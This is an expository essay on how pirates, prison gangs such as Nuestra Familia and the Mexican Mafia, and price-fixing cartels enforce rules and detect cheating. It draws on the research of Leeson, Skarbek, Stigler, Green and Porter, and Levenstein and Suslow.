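Each pirate had to agree to the articles before the voyage. Leeson argues that this made the rules largely self-enforcing, because men who objected to a rule could look for another crew before they had a chance to break it, and nobody who stayed could claim that he didn't know it. Each man had also seen the others swear to the articles, so he could expect their help against a thief he might be afraid to confront alone.

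Pirates who had agreed to a constitution were still tempted to steal. The thief gains £79 if nobody finds the silver, so some crews carried out random searches.

The lack of courts may not fully explain why pirates wrote articles, because privateers wrote them too. Privateers sailed private warships with a government license to rob enemy merchants, so they could enforce agreements in court. The men on Woodes Rogers's privateering voyage of 1708 to 1711 still signed a constitution similar to those of pirates. Under its rules, anyone who hid plunder for more than 24 hours lost his shares, and the first man to sight a valuable prize received a reward. Written rules seem to be useful whenever a large crew lives on shares of plunder.

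Unlike pirates, privateers didn't elect their captains, because investors owned the ships and wanted someone aboard who answered to them. This supports Leeson's view that pirates could elect their captains because they had no absent owners. He also compares five voyages of exploration and finds less friction under the more democratic leaders, but so few voyages, spread over four centuries, are weak evidence.

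### Why pirates had no godfather

A Sicilian mafioso couldn't vote out his boss as easily as a pirate could vote out his captain. Leeson and Rogers's *Organizing Crime* attributes the difference to how easily rival groups can start. Where they can start easily, competition drives down profits, and criminals gain by agreeing to limit it. They can enforce the agreement with violence, but if every member may punish suspected cheats, one mistake can start a war. Giving that power to a single boss is safer, even though he may use it to rob them.

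Suppose an agreement to limit competition would raise each man's income from 10 to 16, and a boss would take 4 of that. Each man would keep 12, so he would be better off with a boss. But if starting a rival operation is so expensive that each man already earns 15, a boss would leave him worse off.

Pirates needed a ship with cannon, at least five men to sail it, experience at sea, and knowledge of where merchant ships would pass and who would buy stolen goods, whereas in Sicily one man with a gun could sell protection. Leeson and Rogers calculate that even at the peak of piracy, about 2,400 pirates made up only 30 crews. These crews could have divided up the sea, since many pirates lived together between voyages on New Providence, an island in the Bahamas, where they could plan openly.

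The theory fits other groups less well, however. Privateers needed the same kind of ship, guns and crew as pirates, yet their captains had far more power. Leeson and Rogers could reply that their theory covers only criminals, but they also mention small youth gangs with little hierarchy, and a youth gang is surely cheap to start.

Starting a pirate crew may not have been very expensive either, at least for men who were already pirates. A large crew could capture a merchant ship and put some of its own men aboard. More than 70 percent of the British and American pirates of the period had some connection to one of three captains. Leeson and Rogers cite this to show how well pirates knew each other, but it would also be true if crews often split to form new ones.

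Leeson and Rogers's best additional evidence comes from heroin, which requires laboratories, skilled chemists and foreign suppliers. As the theory predicts, mafiosi who entered the trade in the 1970s could work with anyone, including outsiders, and often didn't need their boss's permission. Yet Riina was taking control of the Sicilian commission in the same years, so the Mafia became more centralized while its members traded more freely. Leeson and Rogers note that the Palermo commission stopped holding full meetings after 1994, but they accept that police pressure may partly explain this.

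Ownership and the ease of leaving explain the contrast between pirates and the Mafia at least as well as the difficulty of starting a group does. Pirates who disliked their captain could leave in a captured ship and rob merchants elsewhere. A mafioso couldn't resign from the Mafia, and if he left his town, he would lose the customers who feared or trusted him there.

### How much can historians know?

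Most of what people believe about life on pirate ships comes from one book, *A General History of the Pyrates* (1724), published under the name Captain Charles Johnson. Kuhn stresses in *Life Under the Jolly Roger* how heavily later writers depend on it. Hanna (2015) adds in *Well-Behaved Pirates Seldom Make History* that Johnson's book and the trial records feature unusually rebellious men, and that many sailors who committed piracy later settled down quietly ashore.

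In *Pirate democracy*, the historian E. T. Fox (2007) counted only five complete sets of pirate articles, none of them originals. Three are in Johnson's book, and a surgeon wrote down one of the other two from memory. Four of the five do not mention electing or removing officers, and Fox didn't have the fifth to hand. The evidence for elections and for the quartermaster's powers therefore comes mainly from descriptions of pirate crews rather than from the articles themselves.

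Some of these descriptions don't depend on Johnson. Snelgrave wrote from his own experience, and Fox found a trial document that describes pirates signing articles and reports that a crew replaced its captain, Thomas Anstis. Wilson (2018), in *Imperial authority and piratical voyages in the early eighteenth century*, uses the confessions of nineteen men who sailed under Roberts and his predecessor, Howell Davis. Men facing execution had reason to lie about their own part in the piracy, but less reason to lie about how a crew divided its plunder.

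Fox suspects that most evidence of pirate democracy comes from one network, the crews that gathered in the Bahamas after 1713 and their successors, including Roberts's crew. He also suggests that a captain may have consulted his men only because he had no way to force them. Leeson could accept that explanation, since he too thinks that pirates limited their captains' power for practical reasons.

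In his doctoral thesis, *'Piratical Schemes and Contracts'* (2013), Fox argues that pirates were less equal and less democratic than their reputation suggests, and that they copied nearly all their practices from lawful society. England, for example, had a fund for wounded sailors a century before pirates did. This weakens Leeson's claim that pirates were political pioneers, but rules can still prevent theft even if they are copied.

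The argument from consent is weakest for people who never had a choice. Rediker found that most pirates joined voluntarily from captured ships, but others were forced. *Villains of all nations* recounts how William Fly's crew took five ships in 1726 before a group of forced men rose up and captured him.

Leeson cites an estimate, based on 23 crews, that 25 to 30 percent of an average crew was of African descent. The estimate doesn't show how many of these men were free or had a vote. Johnson, in *A General History of the Pyrates*, describes a Black man whom Blackbeard had "bred up" and ordered to blow up the ship if the navy boarded it. The buccaneers, 17th-century raiders whose articles were a model for later pirates, used slaves as payment. A man who lost his right arm received 600 pieces of eight or six slaves.

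Pirate careers were also short. The number of active pirates fell from around 2,000 in 1718 to fewer than 200 by 1726, and Hanna quotes an old claim that a pirate could expect to live less than six months. If pirates survived six months on average and their risk of death was constant, a pirate had about an 85 percent chance of surviving another month but a 14 percent chance of surviving another year. By the reasoning in the first section, pirates could trust each other to share small monthly prizes much more easily than one large yearly prize.

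No crew stayed together long enough to show whether its articles could have kept order for decades. The articles didn't need to last that long, because the men planned to break up once they were rich.

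## How do prison gangs enforce rules and debts?

Prisoners can't choose their company, and a prisoner may have to live for years beside a man who owes him money. He can't ask a guard to collect payment for heroin, so prisoners need their own way to enforce deals. Yet California ran prisons for more than a hundred years before powerful gangs appeared in them. In *The political economy of criminal governance*, Skarbek (2024) attributes the rise of these gangs to the growing size and diversity of the prison population.

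### The convict code

Until the late 1950s, California's prisoners relied on unwritten norms they called the convict code. A man was not supposed to lie, steal, complain, inform or leave a debt unpaid. Nobody had the job of enforcing the code, but prisoners who broke it lost the friends who supported them and became easier targets for thieves and bullies.

The code worked while prisoners knew one another's reputations. *Covenants without the Sword?* (Skarbek 2016) reports that California held a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006, when its prisons averaged 5,200 men. A prisoner who can keep track of 250 others knows half the men in a prison of 500, but only about 5 percent in a prison of 5,200. The number of prisons also grew, from 4 in 1945 to 35 in 2015, so a man with a bad reputation in one could be unknown in another.

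The population also became more diverse. White prisoners outnumbered minority prisoners two to one in 1951, but by 2011 minority prisoners outnumbered white prisoners three to one. The chance that two randomly chosen prisoners belonged to different ethnic groups rose from about 56 to 69 percent. Skarbek argues that people in large, diverse populations agree less about what counts as bad behavior and are less willing to share the work of punishing it.

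Killings, stabbings and riots increased in the 1950s and 1960s, and prisoners formed the first gangs to protect themselves. The gangs soon found that they could use the same strength to sell drugs and extort money.

Other writers have blamed street gangs, whose members brought their loyalties to prison. Skarbek objects that order inside prisons sometimes changes quickly without any obvious change outside, and that it can differ between prisons whose inmates come from similar neighborhoods. So street gangs can't be the whole explanation, though they may have contributed.

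### How a group answers for a debt

Almost every man who enters a California prison now has to join a racial or ethnic group, even if he has never belonged to a gang. Most of these groups answer to a prison gang, which may have few full members. The Mexican Mafia, a gang of Hispanic prisoners from Southern California, had only about 300 full members when the state's men's prisons held nearly 160,000 people. Each group is responsible for its members' behavior and debts.

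Suppose a white prisoner wants $200 worth of heroin on credit from a Hispanic dealer. The dealer doesn't know the buyer, but he knows the reputation of the buyer's group, and he has only about seven main groups to keep track of. If the buyer doesn't pay, the dealer's group can take the matter to the leader of the buyer's group, known as the shot-caller. The buyer's group may then pay the $200 or make the buyer work off the debt, perhaps by attacking someone for his creditors. More often, it beats him badly enough to satisfy them.

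A gang can also hand an indebted member over to his creditors. One former gang leader recalled giving up a member who had run up a large drug debt. The creditors took the man to a cell and beat him severely. The leader said that otherwise everyone would have had to fight, which was "bad for business".

Guards respond to riots by locking down whole cell blocks, along with all members of the racial groups involved. If a lockdown would cost a group $5,000 in drug sales, its leader would rather pay a member's $200 debt than risk a riot over it. But a group that always paid would encourage its members to borrow more than they could repay, so it also has reason to punish the debtor.

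Collective responsibility also helps with the last-deal problem. A prisoner due for release next month has little to lose by cheating a dealer, but his group has reason to make him pay because its remaining members will still want credit. This works only if the debtor can't escape his group's authority by joining another, so membership is permanent and nobody may belong to two groups. Skarbek thinks this helps explain why prisoners segregate themselves by race more strictly than they did in the 1940s, since race lets a stranger quickly tell which group is responsible for a man.

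A group that must answer for its members has reason to screen them. Shot-callers inspect new arrivals' court and prison papers, looking for enemies and sex offenders. They have sex offenders beaten, often repeatedly, until the offenders ask officials for protective custody. Groups also want their rivals to take in newcomers quickly, even though this makes the rivals larger, because lending is safer when every borrower has a guarantor. One white prisoner complained that he had to remind the Black prisoners several times that they had "a new boy on the yard".

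Collective responsibility can also make a small quarrel much worse. A fight between two men from different groups automatically involves both groups, so leaders try to stop fights early, order members to apologize, or have the two men settle the quarrel privately in a cell. When leaders fail, many people who had nothing to do with the quarrel may have to fight.

### The constitution of Nuestra Familia

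A gang strong enough to protect its members can also rob them. Nuestra Familia ("Our Family") tried to reduce this danger with a written constitution. Hispanic prisoners formed the gang in the 1960s, mostly for men from rural Northern California.

Recruits had reason to worry about how the gang's leaders would treat them, because they had to commit for life before they could find out. A candidate studied the gang's activities, such as making knives, and then had to prove himself, usually through violence. The gang called this "blood in, blood out", meaning that a man got in by attacking or killing an enemy and got out only by dying.

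The constitution set up four ranks and gave most leaders somebody to fear.

| Rank | How a man gets the position | Who can act against him |
|---|---|---|
| General | The previous General names him as successor | All the Captains together |
| Captain (up to ten, usually in separate prisons) | The General appoints him in wartime; his men elect him in peacetime if the General has dismissed his predecessor | The General |
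| Lieutenant | His Captain judges his experience and leadership | His Captain, subject to appeal in peacetime |
| Soldier | He passes the gang's training and tests | His Lieutenant and Captain |

The first article gives the General unlimited power, but later articles restrict much of it. In peacetime he can dismiss a Captain but can't choose the replacement, so he can't fill the posts with friends. If all the Captains sign a statement against him, he loses his authority at once and the highest-ranking Captain takes over. If he claims the signatures are false, a Soldier checks with the Captains.

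Removing a General is still hard because every Captain has to agree. If there are ten Captains and each is 90 percent likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is only about 35 percent. The Captain who starts collecting signatures also risks that someone will tell the General, who can dismiss him. But the requirement makes it harder for a faction to take over the gang the way Totò Riina's allies took over the Sicilian commission.

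An attempt on the General's life automatically puts the gang at war, which lets him appoint Captains himself. This discourages coups, but it may also lead a General who fears removal to prefer war to peace.

These rules gave a recruit who feared his own gang some protection, though less than they gave an officer. A Lieutenant who thought his Captain had demoted him unfairly could appeal to the General, who had to send at least three Soldiers to investigate. They could restore the Lieutenant's rank or discipline the Captain. An ordinary Soldier could hope that the General would act on serious complaints about his Captain, and could then vote for a new Captain. He couldn't vote out the General the way a pirate crew could vote out its captain.

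The constitution also dealt with enemies who moved between prisons. Lieutenants kept a "Bad News List" of the gang's enemies and checked it every day against the list of arriving prisoners. If they found a match, they arranged for someone to attack or kill that prisoner.

Skarbek concludes that the gang's constitution has worked well enough, though not perfectly, citing the gang's survival for about sixty years and its continued ability to attract recruits. But a frightened prisoner may join a badly led gang if the alternative is to face its rivals alone. So the gang's survival is better evidence that members find it useful than that its leaders obey the rules.

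### Taxing dealers who expect to go to jail

The Mexican Mafia also collects money from people outside prison. In *Governance and Prison Gangs*, Skarbek (2011) used federal indictments and other legal documents to study how the gang taxes Hispanic street gangs that sell drugs in Los Angeles. The city has an estimated 21,000 Hispanic street gang members, about seventy for every full member of the Mexican Mafia. Some of the Mexican Mafia's senior members are in Pelican Bay, a prison more than 700 miles away. Even so, the street gangs typically pay the Mexican Mafia 25 to 30 percent of their revenue.

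Los Angeles drug dealers pay the Mexican Mafia because they expect to go to jail. Nearly half of the people on parole in Los Angeles in 2004 were back in prison within three years. Los Angeles County has almost ten million people but only a few jails, so dealers from many neighborhoods end up in the same places. A new arrival has few allies and no weapon, while the Mexican Mafia's supporters are organized and often armed. Even a dealer who never goes to jail may have a brother or friend inside, whom the gang can use as a hostage.

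Suppose a dealer has a 20 percent chance of going to jail this year and would give $50,000 to avoid what happens there to men who haven't paid the gang's tax. He will then pay any tax below $10,000, which is 20 percent of $50,000. If his chance of going to jail were 5 percent, he would pay no more than $2,500.

In return for taxes, the Mexican Mafia settles disputes over territory, enforces deals and sends people to kill thieves who have robbed those who pay them. Many street gangs put the number 13 in their names to warn others that the Mexican Mafia protects them. In the 1990s, it also banned drive-by shootings because they drew police attention to everyone in the drug trade, so trouble caused by any one gang reduced the Mexican Mafia's income.

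Skarbek explains these services with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". A bandit who is passing through steals everything he can carry, but one who stays does better to take a regular share and keep other thieves away, because his victims will then have more for him to take next year. The services are better evidence that the gang governs than the tax rate is, since an extortionist who provided nothing would also leave dealers enough to stay in business. However, prosecutors wrote many of the documents and had reason to stress the gang's power.

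The Mexican Mafia can tax only people it can find and threaten. Drug dealers are visible to the gang because they have to attract customers, but a skilled jewel thief can stay hidden. Law-abiding residents are hard to threaten because they don't expect to go to jail and can call the police. Black and white dealers have their own groups to protect them in jail. The gang can't tax Hispanic dealers in Santa Clara County either, because Nuestra Familia controls the jails there and taxes those dealers itself.

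Fear of jail is a powerful reason to pay, but some dealers refuse even where these conditions hold. To stay independent, the Maravilla gangs of East Los Angeles didn't pay from 1993 to 2006, even though their members suffered constant attacks in jail. One member recalled that four or five men broke his jaw and ribs.

Tougher policing can increase a prison gang's power, because that power depends on the fear of jail. Lessing (2011) makes this argument with a formal model in *A Hole at the Center of the State*. If the police double the chance of jail for the dealer above, from 20 to 40 percent, the gang's threat becomes worth $20,000. Longer sentences have a similar effect, because a prisoner spends more time where the gang can hurt him.

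The police could avoid this by concentrating arrests on dealers who cooperate with the gang, so that paying it became more dangerous than refusing. But they usually can't tell who has paid. Lessing finds that more arrests need not strengthen the gang if sentences become short enough. In his model, some people also respond to tougher policing by giving up crime, so a crackdown can reduce crime while giving the gang more power over those who remain. He quotes an FBI agent who said "I think I've made them stronger" after spending ten years on a case that ended in life sentences for three leaders of a Texas prison gang.

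### Prisons without gangs

Skarbek predicts that prisoners will organize themselves most where officials do the least, and that they will need gangs or other central authorities only where there are too many prisoners for everyone to know one another. He compared prisons in several countries to test both predictions.

| Prisons | Number of prisoners | What officials provide | How prisoners keep order |
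|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Denmark and Sweden | Average of 68 to 88 per prison | About one staff member per prisoner, good conditions | Shunning |
| England and Wales | Average of 710 per prison | About one staff member for every two prisoners | Individual reputation |
| California, women | About 5,400 in the whole state | Same state system as the men | Small, overlapping "families" |
| California, men | Nearly five times the English average per prison | Guards who leave daily disputes to prisoners | Racial groups under gangs |
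| San Pedro, Bolivia | About 1,500 | Guards at the perimeter, little food | Elected delegates |

In one Norwegian prison, inmates avoided drug debts by sharing. Staff gave them an opioid as treatment, and many hid part of the dose to share, expecting others to do the same for them. The housing units held only 20 to 30 men, many of whom already knew each other, so everyone could see who failed to share. One man said it was impossible to get into debt there.

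The sociologist Coretta Phillips and her colleagues interviewed 110 prisoners in two English prisons and found no sign of gangs like California's. When two men fought, other prisoners did not join in.

Comparing men and women prisoners in California helps separate the effect of the number of prisoners on gang formation from that of ethnic diversity. Women prisoners were as ethnically mixed as the men in 2011, but there were far fewer of them and they didn't form gangs. Skarbek cites figures from England and Wales showing that women in prison assault each other about twice as often as men do, which is evidence against the explanation that women don't form gangs because they are less violent.

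San Pedro prison shows that prisoners can create a central authority without a gang. Inmates buy their cells, and delegates of its eight housing sections witness the sales and stamp the contracts. Inmates with debts cannot stand for election. Cell owners have a reason to support good rules, because a cell in a well-run section sells for more. With about 190 people in each section, voters can also know the candidates.

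Skarbek chose these cases to cover a wide range of conditions, so they can't isolate the effect of size. Small prisons often have more staff, and English prisoners usually serve their sentences near home, among people who know them. A better comparison comes from the Los Angeles County jail, where gangs are powerful in the general population but absent from the dorms for gay and transgender prisoners, which hold about 100 people each. But officials also supervise these dorms more carefully than the rest of the jail.

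A criminal brotherhood with its own code and courts, the *vory v zakone* ("thieves in law"), developed in Soviet labor camps. This casts doubt on Skarbek's claim that the camps had no prison gangs because officials left prisoners no freedom to organize.

### The PCC in Brazil

Brazil fits the prediction about official neglect very well. In one prison, five officers were in charge of 4,200 men. Prisoners in such prisons sometimes created their own debt courts. At Carandiru, a prison in São Paulo, a creditor couldn't attack a debtor without first going to the leader of his wing, who heard both men and set a deadline for settling the matter.

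The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Command of the Capital, took this much further. Officials in São Paulo claimed to have dismantled the gang in 2002, but in May 2006 it attacked hundreds of police and civilian targets and started riots in more than 90 prisons. The attacks stopped abruptly after the government made concessions. Lessing reports that the gang had about 80,000 members by then.

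The PCC once enforced its rules with gruesome killings, but it later introduced courts and penalties scaled to the offense, and banned prisoners from carrying knives. Benjamin Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis studied its internal records. According to Skarbek's summary of their findings, the gang supplies drugs on consignment, keeps detailed accounts of loans, and punishes defaulters relatively lightly. These consignments are the same kind of credit as the "fronting" described in the first section, but on a much larger scale.

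Light punishment lets a dealer who lost his drugs to the police keep working and repay the gang. Good records probably help too, since with them the gang can tell a first failure from a fifth and refuse more credit to someone with a bad history.

Killings in São Paulo's prisons fell substantially after the PCC consolidated its power in 2006. Its courts may have contributed to the decline, but so may the defeat of its rivals, as with the Sicilian commission after Riina's victory. The PCC also shows that a powerful gang doesn't require unusual ethnic diversity, since Brazil's prison population is only slightly more mixed than that of England and Wales.

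### Do gangs prevent violence or cause it?

Gangs cause much of the violence that they claim to control. Nuestra Familia requires recruits to attack people, and drug debts lead to many beatings. The gangs' courts are also often unfair. A man may not learn that a gang has condemned him until someone attacks him, and a leader's friends can break rules that others must obey. Skarbek accepts all of this and says he does not consider gangs good.

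Skarbek thinks large, diverse prisons would be even more violent without gangs, unless the state hired many more guards. Nobody can test this directly. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he said there isn't enough data to tell how much of the fall in prison riots and killings since the 1970s is due to gangs and how much to better management. Comparing gang members with other prisoners wouldn't settle the question either, because violent men may be more likely to join.

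Another harm is racial division, since gang rules forbid prisoners to share a cell, a meal or even a cigarette with someone of another race. Skarbek argues that segregation shows strangers who is responsible for whom. This may explain why the rules are useful to gangs, but it doesn't show that the rules began for that reason, because the first gangs formed amid racial hostility from both prisoners and staff.

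Officials have also helped create the system. One white prisoner said officers told him he would associate only with other whites. When guards lock down every member of a racial group after a fight, they too punish collectively, which gives each group a stronger reason to control its members. In 2007 the warden of San Quentin said the department had "pretty much given over control" of the general population to gangs.

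Skarbek proposes making prisons smaller and safer, and selling prisoners more of what they now buy from gangs. He predicts that gangs would become much weaker if California, which he says has about 31 prisons, built another 100. Mobile phones may make gangs harder to weaken. Wardens have told him that phones undermine all their efforts to suppress gangs, because a gang leader can now find out almost at once what a prisoner did in his last prison.

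## How do price-fixing firms catch and punish a member that cheats?

Managers who fix prices often don't know whether anyone has cheated. A firm that has agreed to charge $10 can quietly sell to a rival's customer at $9 and tell the other firms that it is keeping its word. In a prison gang, by contrast, everyone can see when a member hasn't paid a debt, and the gang can beat him for it.

### How soon must the others find out?

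Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit of π in each period, so each earns π/n. One of them can undercut the others slightly and take the whole of π until they find out, k periods later. After that the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything. An honest firm can expect

(π/n) / (1 − δ)

and a cheat can expect

π(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = π(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ).

Honesty pays if the first is at least as large as the second, which gives

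δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion for any number of firms when the others react to cheating after one period, and for two firms when the reaction takes longer. With four firms, the discount factor must be at least 0.75 if the others find out after one period and about 0.91 if they take three. A larger cartel needs more patient members because each honest firm gets a smaller share, while a cheat still takes the whole market until the others react.

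These thresholds are harder to meet when the cartel itself may not last. If large companies value next year's profit at 0.91 of this year's, four of them could take three years to find a cheat and still hold together, ignoring the risk that the cartel ends for other reasons. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …*, estimate that a cartel has a 17 percent chance each year of collapsing or of coming to the authorities' attention. Allowing for that risk reduces the yearly discount factor to about 0.75, which leaves the firms much less time to find a cheat.

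| Firms | Threshold if the others find out after one period | Threshold if they take three periods | Longest safe delay at a yearly discount factor of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 29 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 12 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 4 months |

A ten-firm cartel that relied on members' annual accounts would therefore struggle to survive, but it might last if it had monthly sales figures. This helps explain why cartels put so much work into monitoring. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, and found that about 80 percent exchanged information on sales, production or prices.

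Buyers can make collusion harder by placing fewer, larger orders. A firm that undercuts the others then wins a bigger contract, and the others have to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this reason.

The calculation overstates the temptation to cheat, since few firms have enough factories to supply a whole market. A cheating firm usually takes only a few customers, which earns it less but is much harder to notice.

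### Was it cheating or bad luck?

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that policing a cartel is mainly a problem of information. A firm gains little from an open price cut because the others will match it, so it cuts prices secretly. It may disguise the cut as some other improvement in terms and, if the others complain, blame a disobedient employee. The other firms can't rely on customers to report what they paid, because customers often invent low offers to get a better price. Rayon buyers, for example, spread rumors that some producers had already cheated, hoping to tempt the rest. According to a lawsuit by their customers, makers of computer memory chips set up an email list to ask one another about prices instead of relying on what buyers told them.

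Rivals will soon find out about a cheating firm that offers discounts to many buyers. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one out of 100, and is almost certain to hear about at least one out of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected firms to keep to the agreed price for small buyers and to cheat when they sold to large ones.

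Governments that open sealed bids in public make it especially easy for a cartel to detect cheating. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment took turns submitting the winning bid for switchgear, using a formula known as "phases of the moon". If a firm had bid low out of turn, the others would have known at once.

In private sales, a firm has to infer cheating from the customers it loses. Suppose it has 100 regular customers, each with a 90 percent chance of staying another year. It expects to lose ten, but chance typically moves that number by about three, so a rival could win three customers with secret discounts and probably escape suspicion. With 400 customers, the firm expects to lose 40, give or take six, so a rival can safely take only about six, or 1.5 percent of the total instead of 3 percent. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to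 someone who keeps losing at dice and must decide whether the die is loaded.

Stigler thought the best remedies for cheating were to fix each firm's share of the market or to assign every customer to one seller. New York's garbage carters assigned customers, with the Mafia's help. Both methods make cheating easier to detect, but the methods themselves are also easier for prosecutors to detect.

### Price wars that nobody deserved

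*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can observe the market price but not one another's output. The firms agree on a "trigger price". If the market price falls below it, they all stop restricting their output for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. They respond this way whether the price fell because a firm produced too much or because demand was weak.

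No firm in the model ever cheats, because the threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable. The firms can work this out, so when the price falls they know that weak demand is to blame. They still fight a price war, because if they ignored a low price, any of them could overproduce next time and blame demand. Also, once the others have raised their output, a firm that held back alone would lose money.

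Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version with two firms, which makes it possible to calculate the cost of these wars. In some periods demand vanishes, and a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether that is the reason or its rival has undercut it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. If demand vanishes in one period out of ten, a war of two periods is long enough to deter cheating, and the wars cost the firms about 15 percent of what they could earn if they trusted each other. If demand vanishes in three periods out of ten, each war has to last four periods, and the wars cost the firms nearly half of what they could earn. If it vanishes in half of all periods, no war is long enough to deter cheating.

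Stigler thought cartels collapse because members secretly cut prices, but in Green and Porter's model a price war can be part of a cartel that works. Green and Porter therefore rejected the common argument that antitrust authorities can leave an industry alone if its price agreements seem to keep failing.

Porter tested the model on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s. If the model is right, the railroads should have switched between cooperating and competing, and their rates should have differed in ways that ordinary changes in demand can't explain. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) conclude that the work of Porter and others shows fairly clearly that these switches happened.

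The switches are weaker evidence about why the price wars began, because railroads that actually cheated, abandoned their agreement and later made a new one would have produced much the same pattern. The economist Paul MacAvoy studied the railroad cartels of the period and concluded that they failed because nobody could prevent cheating. Their agreements generally lasted two to five years before a new competitor or secret discounts ended them. Grain brokers learned to store grain in Chicago until the next price war, which left the railroads with less to carry at the high rates. Cooperation among southern railroads lasted about three times as long on average, possibly because their lines competed less directly.

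### Lysine and the year-end settlement

Cartels can avoid many price wars by finding out what each member has sold. In the early 1990s, the producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, reported their sales to one another, and firms that had sold more than their quota compensated those that had sold less. Economists now call this combination the "lysine strategy". *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* (Zhou, 2012) found it in nearly half of the cartels in European Commission decisions between 2002 and 2011.

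The makers of citric acid, who fixed prices in the same years, had a very similar system. Senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", set the broad terms, and lower-level managers, "the sherpas", exchanged sales figures every month. They added up the figures at the end of each year, and a company that had exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had fallen short. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm running ahead of its quota first had to slow its sales so the others could catch up.

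Suppose lysine costs $1 a kilogram to make and the cartel price is $2. A firm secretly sells 1,000 tons above its quota at $1.80 and makes an extra $800,000. At the end of the year it must buy 1,000 tons at $2 from a firm that sold less than its quota. It pays $2 million for lysine it could have made for $1 million, so it ends up $200,000 worse off than if it had not cheated. A firm that exceeded its quota by luck, selling at the full price, makes an extra $1 million and loses it through the same purchase. In both cases the firm that sold too little recovers the $1 million in profit it missed.

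When a member with extra sales settles by buying goods from a competitor, the cartel doesn't have to decide whether those sales came from cheating or luck. Buying goods is also less conspicuous than paying the competitor cash, which would leave a paper trail for investigators. OPEC has used compensation plans too, though its members can announce theirs in public.

Cartel members can lie to each other about their sales, so some cartels have used auditors, outside companies or trade statistics to track sales. Producers of insulated pipes had their auditors certify each year's sales and then exchanged the certificates. Members of the European cartonboard cartel sent regular reports to Fides, a company in Zurich that combined the figures and returned the totals. Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest maker of vitamin B2, checked on its partner Takeda using Japan's export statistics, since Takeda was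 the only cartel member producing there.

The lysine producers' methods for catching and punishing cheats could not protect them from an informer. Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American producer Archer Daniels Midland, cooperated with the FBI, and the cartel broke up in 1995.

### A court for sugar refiners

Between the world wars, American sugar refiners dealt with suspected cheats mainly by talking to them. The refiners met every week through a trade association called the Sugar Institute, where they adjusted to changes in demand and settled points their agreement had left vague. When members found new ways to cheat, the Institute added new rules. This account comes from Levenstein and Suslow's survey, which draws on a study of the Institute by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin.

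A refiner accused of cheating could defend itself before the others, much as in a trial, by producing evidence or by arguing that the accusation made no sense. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, a suspicious fall in the price leads straight to a price war.

When refiners outside the South established that a member had cheated, they ignored the offense or matched the cheat's offer rather than start a price war. Matching makes sense as a punishment because it takes away the customers the cheat hoped to win, and it lowers the price only where the cheat has already lowered it. Members of an international bromine cartel also avoided price wars, in their case by negotiating a payment from the offender. These responses resemble the mild first penalties that successful fishing communities use.

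However, regular meetings can expose a cartel to the authorities. In Levenstein and Suslow's later sample of 81 cartels, those that relied on a trade association had about a fifth of the usual risk of breaking up on their own. But they had about two and a half times the usual risk that the authorities would break them up, probably because an association keeps records and attracts attention.

### How long cartels last

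In most of the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, cartels lasted about five years on average, but their lifespans varied enormously. In a sample of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted decades. A cartel in aluminum phosphide, a pesticide, ended after 11 months because one producer far undercut the agreed price. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown.

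The survey also examined 50 cartels in 19 industries in detail. New competitors ended just over a third of them, disputes over how to revise the agreement ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. Larger statistical studies attribute between 24 and 59 percent of failures to cheating or disagreement, but they combine the two, so they can't show how many cartels ended because of cheating alone.

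Quotas and hearings don't work against a company that never joined the cartel. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and by 1994 the cartel had given up. Some cartels fight outsiders by buying them, refusing to license technology to them or cutting prices in their markets. About a third of the 81 later cartels did something like this.

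Cartel members get into disputes over the agreement because conditions change. A firm that was small when the cartel began may have built a cheaper factory and want a bigger quota. The others have to give up sales or risk losing its cooperation, and no court can decide what share is fair. Price wars often begin as part of this bargaining.

Historians can't always separate these causes from cheating. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model with two firms, the threshold is 0.5 if nobody else can enter the market, but it rises to 0.67 if there is an even chance in every future period that a newcomer will wipe out the profits. Members who expect new competition therefore have more reason to cheat, so when a cartel ended in cheating, outsiders may have already doomed it.

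### Does retaliation destroy cartels?

The 81 convicted cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, longer than those in most earlier studies. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how various features changed a cartel's risk of breaking up in a given year. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended on their own, and counted a cartel as ending on its own if a member ended it by applying for leniency.

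A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme like the one for citric acid, and their risk of ending on their own was 0.14 times that of the others. The 19 percent that retaliated against cheats, for example with a price war, had about four times the risk of those that didn't. If an ordinary cartel had a 10 percent chance of ending on its own each year, the figures would be about 1.4 percent with compensation and 41 percent with retaliation. A cartel also had more than three times the risk if a member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. This fits the theory, because a firm close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profits.

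Only about 30 of the cartels ended on their own, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Levenstein and Suslow also counted a cartel as having a feature, such as a compensation scheme, if it used one at any point in its life. A cartel that survives longer has more time to set up a compensation scheme, so some of the apparent benefit may just reflect survival. The same problem would make retaliation look helpful, but it looked harmful, so something else must explain that result.

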